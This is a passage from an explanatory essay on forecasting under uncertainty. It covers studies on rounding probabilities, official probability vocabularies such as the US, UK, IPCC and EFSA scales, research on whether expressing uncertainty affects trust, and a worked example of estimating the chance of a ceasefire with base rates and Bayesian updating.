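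The researchers then used seven equal bands to see where on the scale rounding did harm. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every band, by amounts ranging from about 2% in the middle to 86% at the ends. It also made other forecasters less accurate in the five middle bands, but had mixed effects on their most extreme forecasts. When the researchers used the logarithmic score, rounding improved the whole group's forecasts at the extremes by a median of 7.5%. Overconfidence seems to have made some of the most extreme forecasts less accurate than a vague phrase, as the critics feared.

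On the average question, rounding stopped doing detectable harm at about six bands. On 42% of the questions it took more than seven.

Mathematical skill mattered less than Kent's distinction between poets and mathematicians suggests. Once the researchers controlled for people's accuracy, neither education nor comfort with numbers predicted how finely someone could usefully divide the probability scale. People who had received the training or worked in a team could divide it more finely.

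### How far the test reaches

The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the test can't show whether precise numbers help with events ten years away. It also left out questions about the present, such as whether a country already has a secret weapons programme. Friedman and colleagues expect people to find those easier, but had no data on them. IARPA deliberately asked questions with clear answers, while officials often want to know something vaguer, such as whether sanctions are working.

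Nobody in the tournament forecast in words. An analyst who can only say "likely" might think about a question differently from one who has to choose between 60% and 70%, and rounding numerical forecasts can't reproduce that difference.

The volunteers may also differ from professionals. Friedman and colleagues argue that professionals could do better because they get more training and work together more closely. But Friedman later found that national security officials were overconfident, so rounding might improve their forecasts. Finding out would require running the same test on officials' own numbers.

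### One person's decimal places

The researchers also estimated how many bands each person could use before further detail stopped making a detectable difference. Superforecasters averaged 11.3. In the simplest version of the analysis, the estimate for a man of average age and accuracy who wasn't a superforecaster was 3.6.

Most people may have more than three or four degrees of belief, since small losses are hard to detect in a short record. People who had answered more questions tended to get higher figures. Friedman and colleagues say they can't tell how much of this came from experience and how much from having more data.

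A person's errors probably vary continuously rather than in fixed steps. A bathroom scale that is typically off by half a kilogram still gives a little information in its tenths, which rounding loses. Similarly, when a forecaster is often off by ten points, an event may still be slightly more likely to happen if they say 64% than if they say 61%.

Rounding forecasts into equal bands also treats equal gaps as equally important. Moving from 51% to 54% makes little difference to most decisions, but moving from 96% to 99% cuts the chance of failure from one in 25 to one in 100. Another way to measure precision is to add random errors to someone's forecasts and see how large the errors must be before the score gets clearly worse. This avoids some of the lucky improvements in score that rounding can produce when there are few forecasts.

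No method can detect false precision in a single forecast. One person might say there is a 32.7% chance of drawing a red marble from an urn because they have counted 18 red marbles among 55, and another because the number sounds scientific. Both forecasts will get the same score, and a listener can tell them apart only by asking where the number came from.

### Official dictionaries of probability

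Governments have kept words but tried to make them less vague by giving each phrase a range of probabilities. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, gives analysts two sets of seven terms. They can write "likely" or "probable", for example, but if they mix the sets they must add a note that the terms mean the same thing. The UK government has its own seven terms, called the Probability Yardstick.

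| US phrase | US range | UK phrase | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
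| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The two scales look alike but can attach different phrases to the same probability. A 42% chance of a ceasefire is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale leaves gaps between its ranges and has no phrase for exactly 50%.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research, defines its probability words with overlapping ranges. In its sixth assessment, "likely" means 66% to 100% and "very likely" means 90% to 100%. A 60% chance counts as likely in an intelligence report but not in a climate report.

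Analysts don't always follow these scales. Dhami (2018) found that they express uncertainty in many different ways, leave out some of the official phrases and may use others in unofficial senses. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports an early survey at the CIA, which found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other terms. Kesselman (2008) looked at 58 years of US estimates and found that analysts' favourite word was "will", which leaves no room for doubt and appeared more than 700 times.

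In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the US framework. The analyst wants to replace its seven ranges with four wider ones, arguing that no one can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points. But most of the current ranges are already 15 to 25 points wide. Judging by the rounding test, four ranges would probably lose more information than seven, though this might be worth it if analysts used them.

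Readers interpret the words in their own way. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from the climate panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors intended. People's answers were closer to 50% than the official ranges, even when they could look the ranges up. Their answers were closer to the official ranges when the numbers were printed beside the words.

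### What else a word suggests

Words can also push a reader towards one side. "There is some chance of a ceasefire" and "a ceasefire is doubtful" could both describe a 30% chance, but the first makes people think about how the two countries might sign, and the second about how they might fail to. Kent ran into this problem with his own chart, where the phrase for a 30% chance is "probably not". When the event is dangerous, that phrase makes the danger sound less serious than the analyst means. Kent's only solution was to use a few more words.

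Dhami and the psychologist David Mandel count this among the reasons for using numbers, though numbers don't remove it completely. A minister may react differently to "a 30% chance that they sign" and "a 70% chance that they don't". But the minister can work out either figure by subtracting the other from 100%, which isn't possible with a word like "doubtful".

### Probability is not confidence

Intelligence reports often include a second judgement, called analytic confidence, of how good the basis for a probability is. It is close to the weight of evidence, which is high for a 50% chance that a fair coin lands heads and low for a 50% chance that a boxer beats a wrestler. An analyst might give a ceasefire a 50% chance with low confidence because the only evidence is one informant's report.

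The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low based on the sources, how carefully analysts examined them, and how complex and changeable the situation is. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers had been confusing the two.

The rule hasn't ended the confusion. According to a National Intelligence University paper with information up to April 2019, analysts still disagreed about what confidence levels mean after years of revised guidance. Many reports seemed to use "moderate" by default.

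A US report of January 2017 on Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election included the official probability scale but, according to Friedman and colleagues, used none of the scale's terms in its key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had only "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the claim less likely, or thought it just as likely but trusted the evidence less.

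Likelihood and confidence are separate judgements, but some combinations make no sense. According to the National Intelligence University, an analyst could plausibly say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but it would be nonsensical to say with low confidence that it "almost certainly will invade".

A consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of what they expect it to be after the next piece of news. A forecaster at 50% might think a report due tomorrow is equally likely to raise the figure to 90% or lower it to 10%. A forecaster at 97% can allow at most a 5% chance that the report will lower the figure to 40%, and only if any other report would make the event certain. An analyst who thinks the evidence is so thin that the estimate could easily fall that far shouldn't have said 97%.

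Confidence ratings also address much of the worry about false precision. An analyst could give a ceasefire a 30% chance, with low confidence because the estimate depends on one informant and talks resume on Monday. A minister can then plan around the 30% and ask for an update on Tuesday.

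## What experts and institutions risk by giving a number

An analyst who could write "30%, low confidence" may still prefer "unlikely", because people can hold a number against them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described experts' reasons for avoiding numbers in a 2012 article for Issues in Science and Technology. Some reasons rest on mistaken beliefs about the audience, while others are sensible responses to how employers and the public treat forecasters.

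### Why experts hold back

Fischhoff responds to the worry that a number implies false precision by pointing out that without one, listeners have to guess how sure the expert is. He adds that most audiences are more likely to misread a phrase such as "rare side effect" than a percentage. Some experts also leave out their doubts because they think these are obvious. People tend to overestimate how much others know, so a scientist who thinks any epidemic forecast is clearly rough may never say so.

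Experts may also expect that their audience won't understand probabilities. Many people fail tests of numeracy, but Fischhoff notes that these tests mostly use abstract sums, without the context that gives people a feel for the numbers. As with rain forecasts, listeners often understand the percentage but are unsure what event it refers to. An expert who warns that "environmental damage" is "likely" may blame the public for misunderstanding a warning that had no definite meaning.

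Other experts expect to be punished for being candid. Their bosses may prefer a show of confidence or a vague answer, and their colleagues may object to candor as well. A researcher who explains the limits of their field's experiments can make the field look weaker than a rival field whose researchers don't mention theirs.

Many experts have never learned how to express uncertainty. Medical researchers, for example, often leave the statistics to specialists on their team. Fischhoff recommends a standard form in which experts give a low value, a high value and a few in between. An engineer might say that a bridge has a 5% chance of costing less than $40 million and a 5% chance of costing more than $90 million. Over many such estimates, about one in ten actual costs should fall outside the estimated range. If three in ten do, the engineer is overconfident.

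### A 10% chance of a pandemic

In October 2005, Fischhoff and colleagues surveyed health and technology experts about bird flu before a meeting where the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant brought the two groups together to plan for a pandemic. Most of the public health experts gave about a 10% chance of efficient spread between humans, which is Fischhoff's main example of a number that the public needed and never heard. The technology experts gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks they had probably seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that a pandemic must be likely.

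The health experts had good reason to worry about a 10% chance, because the survey also suggested that the virus might kill 15% of those who caught it. If it infected a fifth of a country of 60 million, 1.8 million people would die at that rate, and a 10% chance of that amounts to an average loss of 180,000 lives. An expert's alarm reflects both the probability and the harm, so listeners can't work out the probability from the alarm alone.

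The press never reported the 10%, so anyone who had imagined a 70% chance could later accuse health officials of exaggerating, and might have trusted them less when they mobilised against H1N1 swine flu in 2009. Publishing the 10% would have protected the officials by showing that they didn't expect a pandemic. It would have helped them much less if the pandemic had come, because people who hear 10% as "no" would have said the experts got it wrong.

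### "Could well happen"

Suppose an analyst tells a minister that there is a 70% chance of a coup. If there is no coup, the minister may remember the analyst as having got it wrong. A colleague who wrote that a coup "could well happen" can say they gave a warning if it happens, and that they never called it likely if it doesn't. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, call this practice "elastic redefinition".

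An analyst who correctly gives a 70% chance to each of 20 events in a year should expect about six of them not to happen. An employer who counts those six as mistakes will blame the analyst even though the probabilities were right, and will find no mistakes by a colleague who wrote "could well happen" 20 times. The analyst could also avoid blame by always saying 50%, but that would be as useless to a minister as the colleague's wording.

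Employers can reduce this problem by judging analysts on their whole record. A 2011 report by the US National Research Council recommended that intelligence analysts routinely give probabilities that managers can check against events. Fischhoff adds that managers have to avoid hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was easier to predict than it was. This bias leads them to blame experts for missing real surprises. But when their own decisions turn out badly, managers are tempted to claim that nobody could have seen it coming.

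Giving a number can also embarrass a whole institution. Tetlock points out that the people who order US drone strikes have no explicit rule for how many civilian deaths are acceptable to kill a terrorist of a given importance. Even if such a rule would save civilians and kill more terrorists, it would leave the Defense Department with a written record of how many civilian deaths it was willing to accept. Superforecasters are more willing than most people to state such trade-offs, and Tetlock suspects that this may keep them from rising very high in politicised organisations.

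### Do audiences punish uncertainty?

Researchers have tested many times whether admitting uncertainty reduces the public's trust in experts, and have found that it usually doesn't. Experts often assume that it does, and a report by the US National Academies said that "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty".

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons distinguished between uncertain advice and advisers who sound unsure of themselves. In 11 studies, 4,806 people received advice about uncertain events such as sports matches, then rated it or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one result was more likely than another. According to Chicago Booth, most participants preferred the uncertain advice when they had to choose, although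 they disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

People may like advice without following it, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023) next looked at what people did with it. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* reports 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned money for accurate predictions. In one study, participants predicted the total points in American football games and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Participants could then submit either their own prediction or the model's.

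Adding the range made people about three percentage points more likely to use the model's prediction. The effect was small, but it appeared in nine of the ten studies on sport and was statistically significant in five. It did not depend on the quality of the advice, so a range can also make bad advice more persuasive.

Experts have some reason to sound more certain than they are. Gaertig and Simmons cite earlier experiments in which people took confidence as a sign of knowledge and preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily check who had been right.

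### A range costs less trust than a caveat

Government statisticians face a similar choice when they publish an estimate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read only that the UK had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

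The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and trust in its source by 0.03, which is practically no effect. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. Experts who avoid numbers to protect their reputation may therefore harm it more than they would by giving a range.

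People who learned that a number could be wrong still trusted its source as much as before. For a statistician, that matters more than the small and reasonable drop in trust in the number itself. Van der Bles and colleagues found the same on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Giving the rate as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", made it seem less certain but had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or the statisticians.

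Those experiments were about present facts, and people might react differently to a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this with 2,309 people in Britain in May 2020. Some read a forecast that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, either alone or with a range of 371 to 1,081. Even this wide range had no significant effect on trust in the forecast or the people who produced it.

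Kerr and colleagues also surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about the share of older patients who needed hospital care. The sample was large enough to detect a small loss of trust in the number when they added a range (0.15 points on a seven-point scale), but they still found no significant loss of trust in the source. A vague caveat lowered trust in the source by 0.12 points. They cite a conflicting study, in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

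The newest review, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), combined 28 experiments and found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, positive or negative. Individually, 23 of the 28 had found no effect. Most of the experiments used invented communicators, so they can't show how people would react to a minister or scientist they already dislike.

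People seem to react badly when experts disagree. *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* covers experiments that portrayed a scientific dispute, and none found that this helped, whereas probabilities and error ranges had either a positive effect or none. A panel whose members privately hold very different views therefore has some reason to publish one agreed phrase, as Kent's colleagues did with "serious possibility".

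Prior beliefs may matter too. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues expected admissions of uncertainty to reduce trust more among people who already agreed with the evidence. Someone who is sure that a vaccine is safe may not welcome a scientist's doubts about a study that supports that belief. But van der Bles and colleagues found no such pattern when they asked people about immigration.

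### After the forecast fails

Most of these experiments measured trust before the outcome was known, but experts mainly fear being blamed afterwards. In the simulated elections described earlier, people trusted a forecasting website less after its favourite lost, even though it had given the underdog a fair chance. So experts have better reason to fear blame than to fear that audiences will reject a probability when they first hear it.

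Experts who admit uncertainty early may still be blamed less if the evidence changes. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read an invented announcement by a health authority that a new COVID-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the evidence then changed, the authority kept more trust if its first announcement had communicated uncertainty. This may be the best selfish reason for an expert to be candid, although the finding comes from one online experiment about an imaginary authority.

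### Numbers before a risky operation

Someone who wants approval for a plan has a further reason to avoid numbers. In 2009, General Stanley McChrystal asked President Obama for 40,000 more soldiers in Afghanistan and wrote that this offered "the best prospect for success". A plan can offer the best prospect and still have only a 20% chance of working. Under US military doctrine, planners must look for the option most likely to succeed, but they don't necessarily have to say how likely that is. In 2015, the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to use percentages for likelihood.

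One argument for such rules is that numbers make a guess look like solid knowledge, which could make leaders too willing to take risks. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and on members of the public. In one imaginary case, the officials considered a hostage rescue. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain location, and others that there was a 65% chance. They rated their support for the mission from 1 to 7 and said how strongly they favoured waiting for more information.

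The researchers first gave 208 officials three cases: the rescue, a drone strike and a plan to help local forces fight insurgents. Each case had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. They gave another 199 officials only the neutral version of the rescue case.

| Group | Cases | Change in support when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| First group of officials | All cases | −0.10 (not significant) |
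| First group of officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 |
| Second group of officials | Neutral hostage rescue | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All cases | −0.45 |

Numbers did not make people more supportive of risky action. The second group of officials also became more willing to wait, with average support for delay rising from 3.14 to 4.11. Friedman and colleagues conclude that numbers make decision makers more cautious. That seems right for the public, but the evidence for officials comes almost entirely from the neutral version of the rescue. The first group's support didn't change significantly in any other version of the three cases.

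Part of the effect may also come from how people interpret "likely". Someone who takes it to mean 80% will find 65% disappointing. That would still be a good reason to use numbers, because the word would have made the mission look safer than the analysts thought it was. But greater caution isn't always better, since hostages may die while officials wait for more information.

Friedman and colleagues also asked the first group of officials and 1,561 members of the public to estimate probabilities themselves. They answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or seven standard phrases. People who used percentages were more overconfident than those who used phrases, especially if they were poor at the task to begin with. If experts protect themselves by hedging, the percentages should have been closer to 50%.

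Someone who is nearly sure may start at 100% and come down only to 95%, whereas "very likely" covers 80% to 95% on the official scale. The officials were also answering a survey, so they had less to lose from a bold answer than an analyst who has to brief the president. The result is still an argument against asking untrained people for percentages, though Friedman and colleagues think training might fix this.

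### Should a jury give a percentage?

Some lawyers believe that courts should avoid numbers even if using them would make verdicts more accurate. The best-known statement of this view is "Trial by Mathematics", a 1971 article by the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe. As Tetlock summarises it, Tribe warned against treating the legal system as a forecasting system that openly weighs the risk of convicting the innocent against the risk of freeing the guilty, because people would lose respect for the courts if judges admitted to making that trade-off.

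Law professors have told Tetlock that they would give up some accuracy to preserve the belief that "beyond a reasonable doubt" really means that. They also want a verdict to be final. If a jury announced an 88% chance that the defendant was guilty, the defendant's family and the victim's family could go on arguing about the other 12%.

Superforecasters tend to dislike this argument even when they understand it. One reply is that courts trade off convicting the innocent against freeing the guilty whether or not anyone mentions it. If juries convict 1,000 people who each have a 97% chance of being guilty, about 30 of those convicted will be innocent. A stricter standard would spare some of them but free more guilty people. The public can't properly debate where to set the standard if nobody is allowed to say what it is.

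A verdict can also be final without being certain. It is a decision to punish or release someone, and a court can enforce it while admitting that some verdicts are wrong. Researchers could estimate how often courts make mistakes without asking any jury for a percentage. Verdicts would then keep much of the finality that Tribe's supporters want, though the estimates might still damage public confidence. The experiments on trust don't settle whether they would, because learning that an unemployment figure might be wrong is very different from learning that an innocent person might be in prison.

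Whatever its merits in court, the argument is much weaker for other experts. A jury has to end a dispute, whereas an intelligence analyst advises a decision-maker, who may change the plan when new information arrives.

### Rain forecasters

Weather forecasters also had reasons to avoid numbers, but the US Weather Bureau began routinely including percentage chances of rain in its public forecasts in the 1960s. Critics still sometimes complain that the percentages confuse people. Fischhoff says some forecasters occasionally try to go back to telling the public less about how much they know.

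Weather forecasters' record is a good argument for continuing to give probabilities. The early forecasts that Brier checked greatly overstated high chances of rain, but American rain forecasts were well calibrated by the time Murphy and Winkler reviewed them in 1984. The foreign policy experts Tetlock studied, by contrast, were generally overconfident.

Rain forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, which probably helped them improve. A forecaster who says 70% once a week will have 84 results in less than two years, enough to reduce the sampling error to about five percentage points. Someone who forecasts one three-year question at a time, like the one about bird flu, could need 252 years to collect as many. But feedback doesn't explain all of the improvement, because meteorologists also gained better instruments and computer models over the same period.

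Frequent forecasts also make it easier to be candid. One dry day after a 70% forecast of rain matters little to a forecaster who will make another forecast tomorrow and whose manager can judge them on hundreds of results. When every forecaster has to give a percentage, nobody can look better than a colleague by saying it "could well rain".

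## How a forecaster arrives at a number

A rain forecaster starts with instruments, computer models and decades of records. A person who is asked whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by 31 December has much less evidence, and may well begin with "nobody can know". They can still reach a number in a few steps. In the example below, today is 1 July and all the figures about wars are hypothetical.

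### What would count as a yes

The forecaster first needs to know exactly what would make the answer yes. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, expects the same of its experts. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) calls a question well defined if some procedure could, at least in principle, settle it for certain. "Will the war end soon?" is too vague to meet this definition. A well-defined version would be "Will both governments, according to the UN Secretary-General's office, sign a written ceasefire agreement by midnight on 31 December?"

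Strict wording like this is easy to judge but can miss what people care about, since the fighting could stop in November without anyone signing anything. "The fighting stops" is closer to what a shipping company wants to know, but people could argue for weeks about how much shelling breaks a truce. Naming in advance the source that will decide the answer settles most of these arguments.

Forecasters often set out to answer one question and then collect evidence about another. For example, a quiet week at the front is good evidence that fewer soldiers will die this winter, but much weaker evidence that the two sides will sign an agreement to stop fighting.

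### Twelve wars out of 80

The forecaster next finds out how often similar events have happened. Suppose 80 past wars between two states had lasted about as long as this one, and in 12 of them the two sides signed a ceasefire within the next six months. The base rate is 12 ÷ 80, or 15%.

The base rate has to cover the same length of time as the question. If 50 of the 80 wars eventually ended in a ceasefire, a forecaster who forgets the deadline will start at 63%.

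Other reference classes would give different base rates. Suppose a ceasefire followed within six months in four of the 16 wars that had an outside mediator (25%) and in two of the 25 fought over a border (8%). Luck has more effect on the smaller classes. The usual formula for sampling error gives about four percentage points for the 15% and about 11 for the 25%.

According to Mellers and colleagues, the Good Judgment Project trained volunteers to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case, and to average when polls, models or experts gave different estimates. Averaging the three base rates gives 16%, so this forecaster keeps the 15%. Both tips were part of a longer course, so we can't tell from the project's success how much either one helped. Forecasters should avoid choosing a class just because it gives the answer they already had in mind.

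### Two pieces of news

The forecaster now turns to this particular war. Suppose a newspaper reports that the two foreign ministers have met in secret. If such reports appear in 60% of wars that are about to end in a ceasefire and 30% of those that aren't, the report is twice as likely when a ceasefire is near.

The sums are easiest with odds, which divide the chance that something will happen by the chance that it won't. A probability of 15% means odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176. The rule for revising them, a form of Bayes' theorem, is

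new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if they will sign ÷ chance of the news if they won't)

The report raises the odds to 0.176 × 2 = 0.353. To turn odds back into a probability, the forecaster divides them by one plus the odds:

0.353 ÷ 1.353 = 0.26, or 26%

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 800 such wars, 120 would end in a ceasefire within six months, and 72 of those would produce a report of a secret meeting. Of the other 680 wars, 204 would also produce such a report. That makes 276 reports, of which 72, or 26%, come before a ceasefire.

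Then one of the armies calls up its reservists. Suppose this happens in 35% of wars that are about to end in a ceasefire and 50% of the others, a ratio of 0.7. The odds become 0.353 × 0.7 = 0.247, and the probability is

0.247 ÷ 1.247 = 0.198, or about 20%

Writing down a ratio takes longer than moving the number by feel, but it makes the forecaster ask how often the same news appears when no deal is coming. The ratio is still a judgement, and the forecast depends on it. If the secret meeting had seemed 1.5 times as likely before a deal, the forecast after the first report would have been 21%, and if it had seemed three times as likely, 35%.

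People who skip that question may take the 60% as the chance of a ceasefire. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) tested for this kind of mistake with a well-known medical problem. About 1% of 40-year-old women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by about eight, but the odds were so low before the test that the chance of cancer is still only 7.8%.

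Another common error is to count the same evidence more than once. If three newspapers report the secret meeting and the forecaster doubles the odds each time, 15% becomes 59%. But if all three relied on the same diplomat, the second and third reports add almost nothing. EFSA's guidance describes two sources of uncertainty as dependent when learning more about one would change an expert's uncertainty about the other. To test for this, the forecaster can ask whether they would still believe the second newspaper if the first withdrew its story.

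A forecaster can also double count evidence that is already in the base rate. Someone who starts from the 25% base rate for wars with a mediator has already accounted for the mediator, so they shouldn't raise the forecast when they read that one has arrived.

### Three months without a signature

By 1 October, half the period has gone and the countries haven't signed. Even if there has been no other news, the forecast should fall, because they have less time left to sign.

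If the chance of signing is the same in each half, the chance of getting through both halves without a ceasefire is the chance of getting through one half, multiplied by itself. The forecaster put the chance of no ceasefire over the whole period at 80%, so the chance for one half is the square root of 0.80:

1 − √0.80 = 1 − 0.894 = 0.106, or about 11%

The forecaster has to decide whether the assumption of a constant rate fits. If the governments have arranged a summit for December, most of the chance of a signing was always in the second half, so the forecast should hardly change.

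Silence can also be evidence against a signing. Suppose the original 20% came from a 25% chance that the talks were serious, with an 80% chance of a signing if they were and no chance if they weren't. Three months without a signature make it less likely that the talks were ever serious, and the forecast falls to about 7%.

The usual error at this step is to leave the number unchanged. Mellers and colleagues report that how often volunteers updated their forecasts was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. Keen volunteers probably also read more, so updating may not explain all of the difference in accuracy. But superforecasters were also better at adjusting their probabilities to the length of time a question covered, which is the skill this step requires.

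### The other ways it could go

A forecaster who has a ceasefire in mind tends to check only whether each piece of news fits a ceasefire. *How generalizable is good judgment?* includes a game that tests for this habit. Players intercept a message sent in the "Alpha" cipher on a low frequency and must work out whether the Red Team or the Blue Team sent it. There are four facts they could look up, which are how often each team uses Alpha and how often each uses low frequencies, but they may choose only two.

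A player who suspects Red may look up both facts about Red, but it is more useful to look up the same fact about both teams. If Red uses the Alpha cipher for 80% of its messages and Blue uses it for 95%, Alpha is slight evidence for Blue, even though the 80% alone seems to confirm the suspicion of Red. In the 1979 experiment that inspired the game, people often chose pairs of facts that couldn't help them. Across all the tests in the 2017 study, superforecasters did as well as or better than ordinary forecasters and students.

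One remedy is to list every way the war could go over the next six months and make the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster considers four possibilities one at a time and gives a signed ceasefire 35%, an unsigned truce 30%, continued fighting 60% and victory for one side 20%. Each figure may sound reasonable, but they add up to 145%. Dividing each by 1.45 brings the total to 100% and lowers the ceasefire to 24%. Rethinking them all would be better, because the forecaster may have exaggerated some more than others.

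Experts sometimes assign probabilities by distributing chips. For EFSA's *Dietary reference values for sodium*, each expert spread 20 chips over the possible values of an uncertain quantity. Each chip was worth 5%, so the total couldn't exceed 100%. For the ceasefire question, a forecaster might put four chips on a signed ceasefire, three on an unsigned truce, 11 on continued fighting, one on victory for either side and one on anything else. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* cites several studies suggesting that the method improves accuracy and reduces overconfidence.

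A forecaster can also check the 20% by breaking the event into steps. If there is a 40% chance that the governments agree on terms in time, and a 50% chance that they then sign by the deadline, the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. The 50% has to be the chance of signing *given* that they have agreed. Using the overall chance of signing would count the difficulty of agreeing twice.

### When someone says "I have no idea"

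Some experts follow all of this and still decline to give a figure. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes how a group at the Stanford Research Institute turned people's judgements into numbers. Analysts still use several methods for doing this.

An interviewer can find an expert's probability without asking for a number. The expert imagines choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. One wins if the countries sign a ceasefire by 31 December, and the other wins if a spinning wheel stops on a red slice. If red covers half the wheel, most people would rather bet on the wheel, which means they think the chance of a ceasefire is below 50%. If red covers 5%, they may prefer to bet on the ceasefire. The interviewer changes the size of the slice until the expert doesn't mind which bet they get. If that happens when red covers 20% of the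 wheel, the expert's probability of a ceasefire is 20%.

An online summary of Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything* describes a version of this test for checking ranges and says that even pretending to bet money improves calibration. For uncertain quantities such as a price or a cost, however, *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* found that people did slightly better when the interviewer named a value and asked for its probability than when the interviewer fixed the probability on a wheel and asked for a value.

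The wheel can also give too low a figure if the expert prefers known chances to unknown ones, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn. The interviewer can check by also offering a bet *against* the ceasefire. Suppose the expert is indifferent between the wheel and the bet at 15% for a signing and at 75% for no signing. These add up to only 90%, which suggests that the expert dislikes betting on the unknown. The two answers put the chance of a ceasefire between 15% and 25%.

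Other people find it easier to start by ruling out absurd values. The Uncertainty Project's *Estimator Calibration* recommends this "absurdity test" for anyone who feels overwhelmed by a question. They start with a range that is far too wide and cut the values they know are extremely unlikely. Hubbard points out in *Calibrated Estimates* that people who don't know an exact value still know some values are impossible or very unlikely. Someone who has no idea how long the war will last could start with a range of one day to a century. They might then rule out less than a month, because the two sides haven't even agreed where to meet, and more than ten years, because neither country could pay for it.

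Starting with a wide range helps because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. According to the summary of Hubbard's book, some studies found that ranges meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value did so only half the time. Hubbard has people check each end separately, since someone giving a 90% range should be 95% sure that the value is below the upper limit. *Health Opportunity Costs* asked experts for 80% ranges instead, because people are typically less overconfident about those.

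These methods can't supply knowledge that a forecaster lacks. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* warns that on some topics no expert knows enough to make informed predictions. Someone who knows nothing about a topic can still use a probability wheel to give a number, so the interviewer should also ask for the reasons behind it.

### A scale that includes "unknown"

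EFSA's experts face similar problems when they judge, for example, whether a disease will reach Europe. Their guidance lets them give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. A range of 10–33% means they would expect their own figure to fall within it if they took the time to work one out.

| Term above the middle | Range | Matching term below the middle | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–90% | Unlikely | 10–33% |
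| Very likely | 90–95% | Very unlikely | 5–10% |
| Extremely likely | 95–99% | Extremely unlikely | 1–5% |
| Almost certain | 99–100% | Almost impossible | 0–1% |

EFSA's term for the middle range, 33–66%, is "about as likely as not".

Experts may choose several neighbouring ranges, define their own or give an exact figure. The guidance suggests that those who feel very uncertain start with the whole scale and strike out any range they don't find credible. Someone who began with "nobody can know" about the ceasefire might strike out everything above 66% and everything below 1%. The remaining range is very wide, but a shipping company could still learn from it not to count on a ceasefire.

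An expert who can't rule out any probability is left with the full range, 0–100%, and reports the answer as inconclusive or unknown. Some experts badly want this option. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, experts complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know", a difference they considered very important.

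Under EFSA's rules, experts who say they can't put even a rough probability on some source of uncertainty may not then call its effect "minor" or "unlikely". An expert who feels able to use such words knows something about the probability, and has to go back and include it. The shipping manager who says that nobody can know and then that it'll probably be fine would break the same rule.

When EFSA's panels tried out the guidance, some experts objected to giving numbers. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) reply in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* that words are ambiguous and can hide value judgements. A scientist who calls a risk "negligible" is partly deciding whether the public should accept it, which is a decision for politicians.

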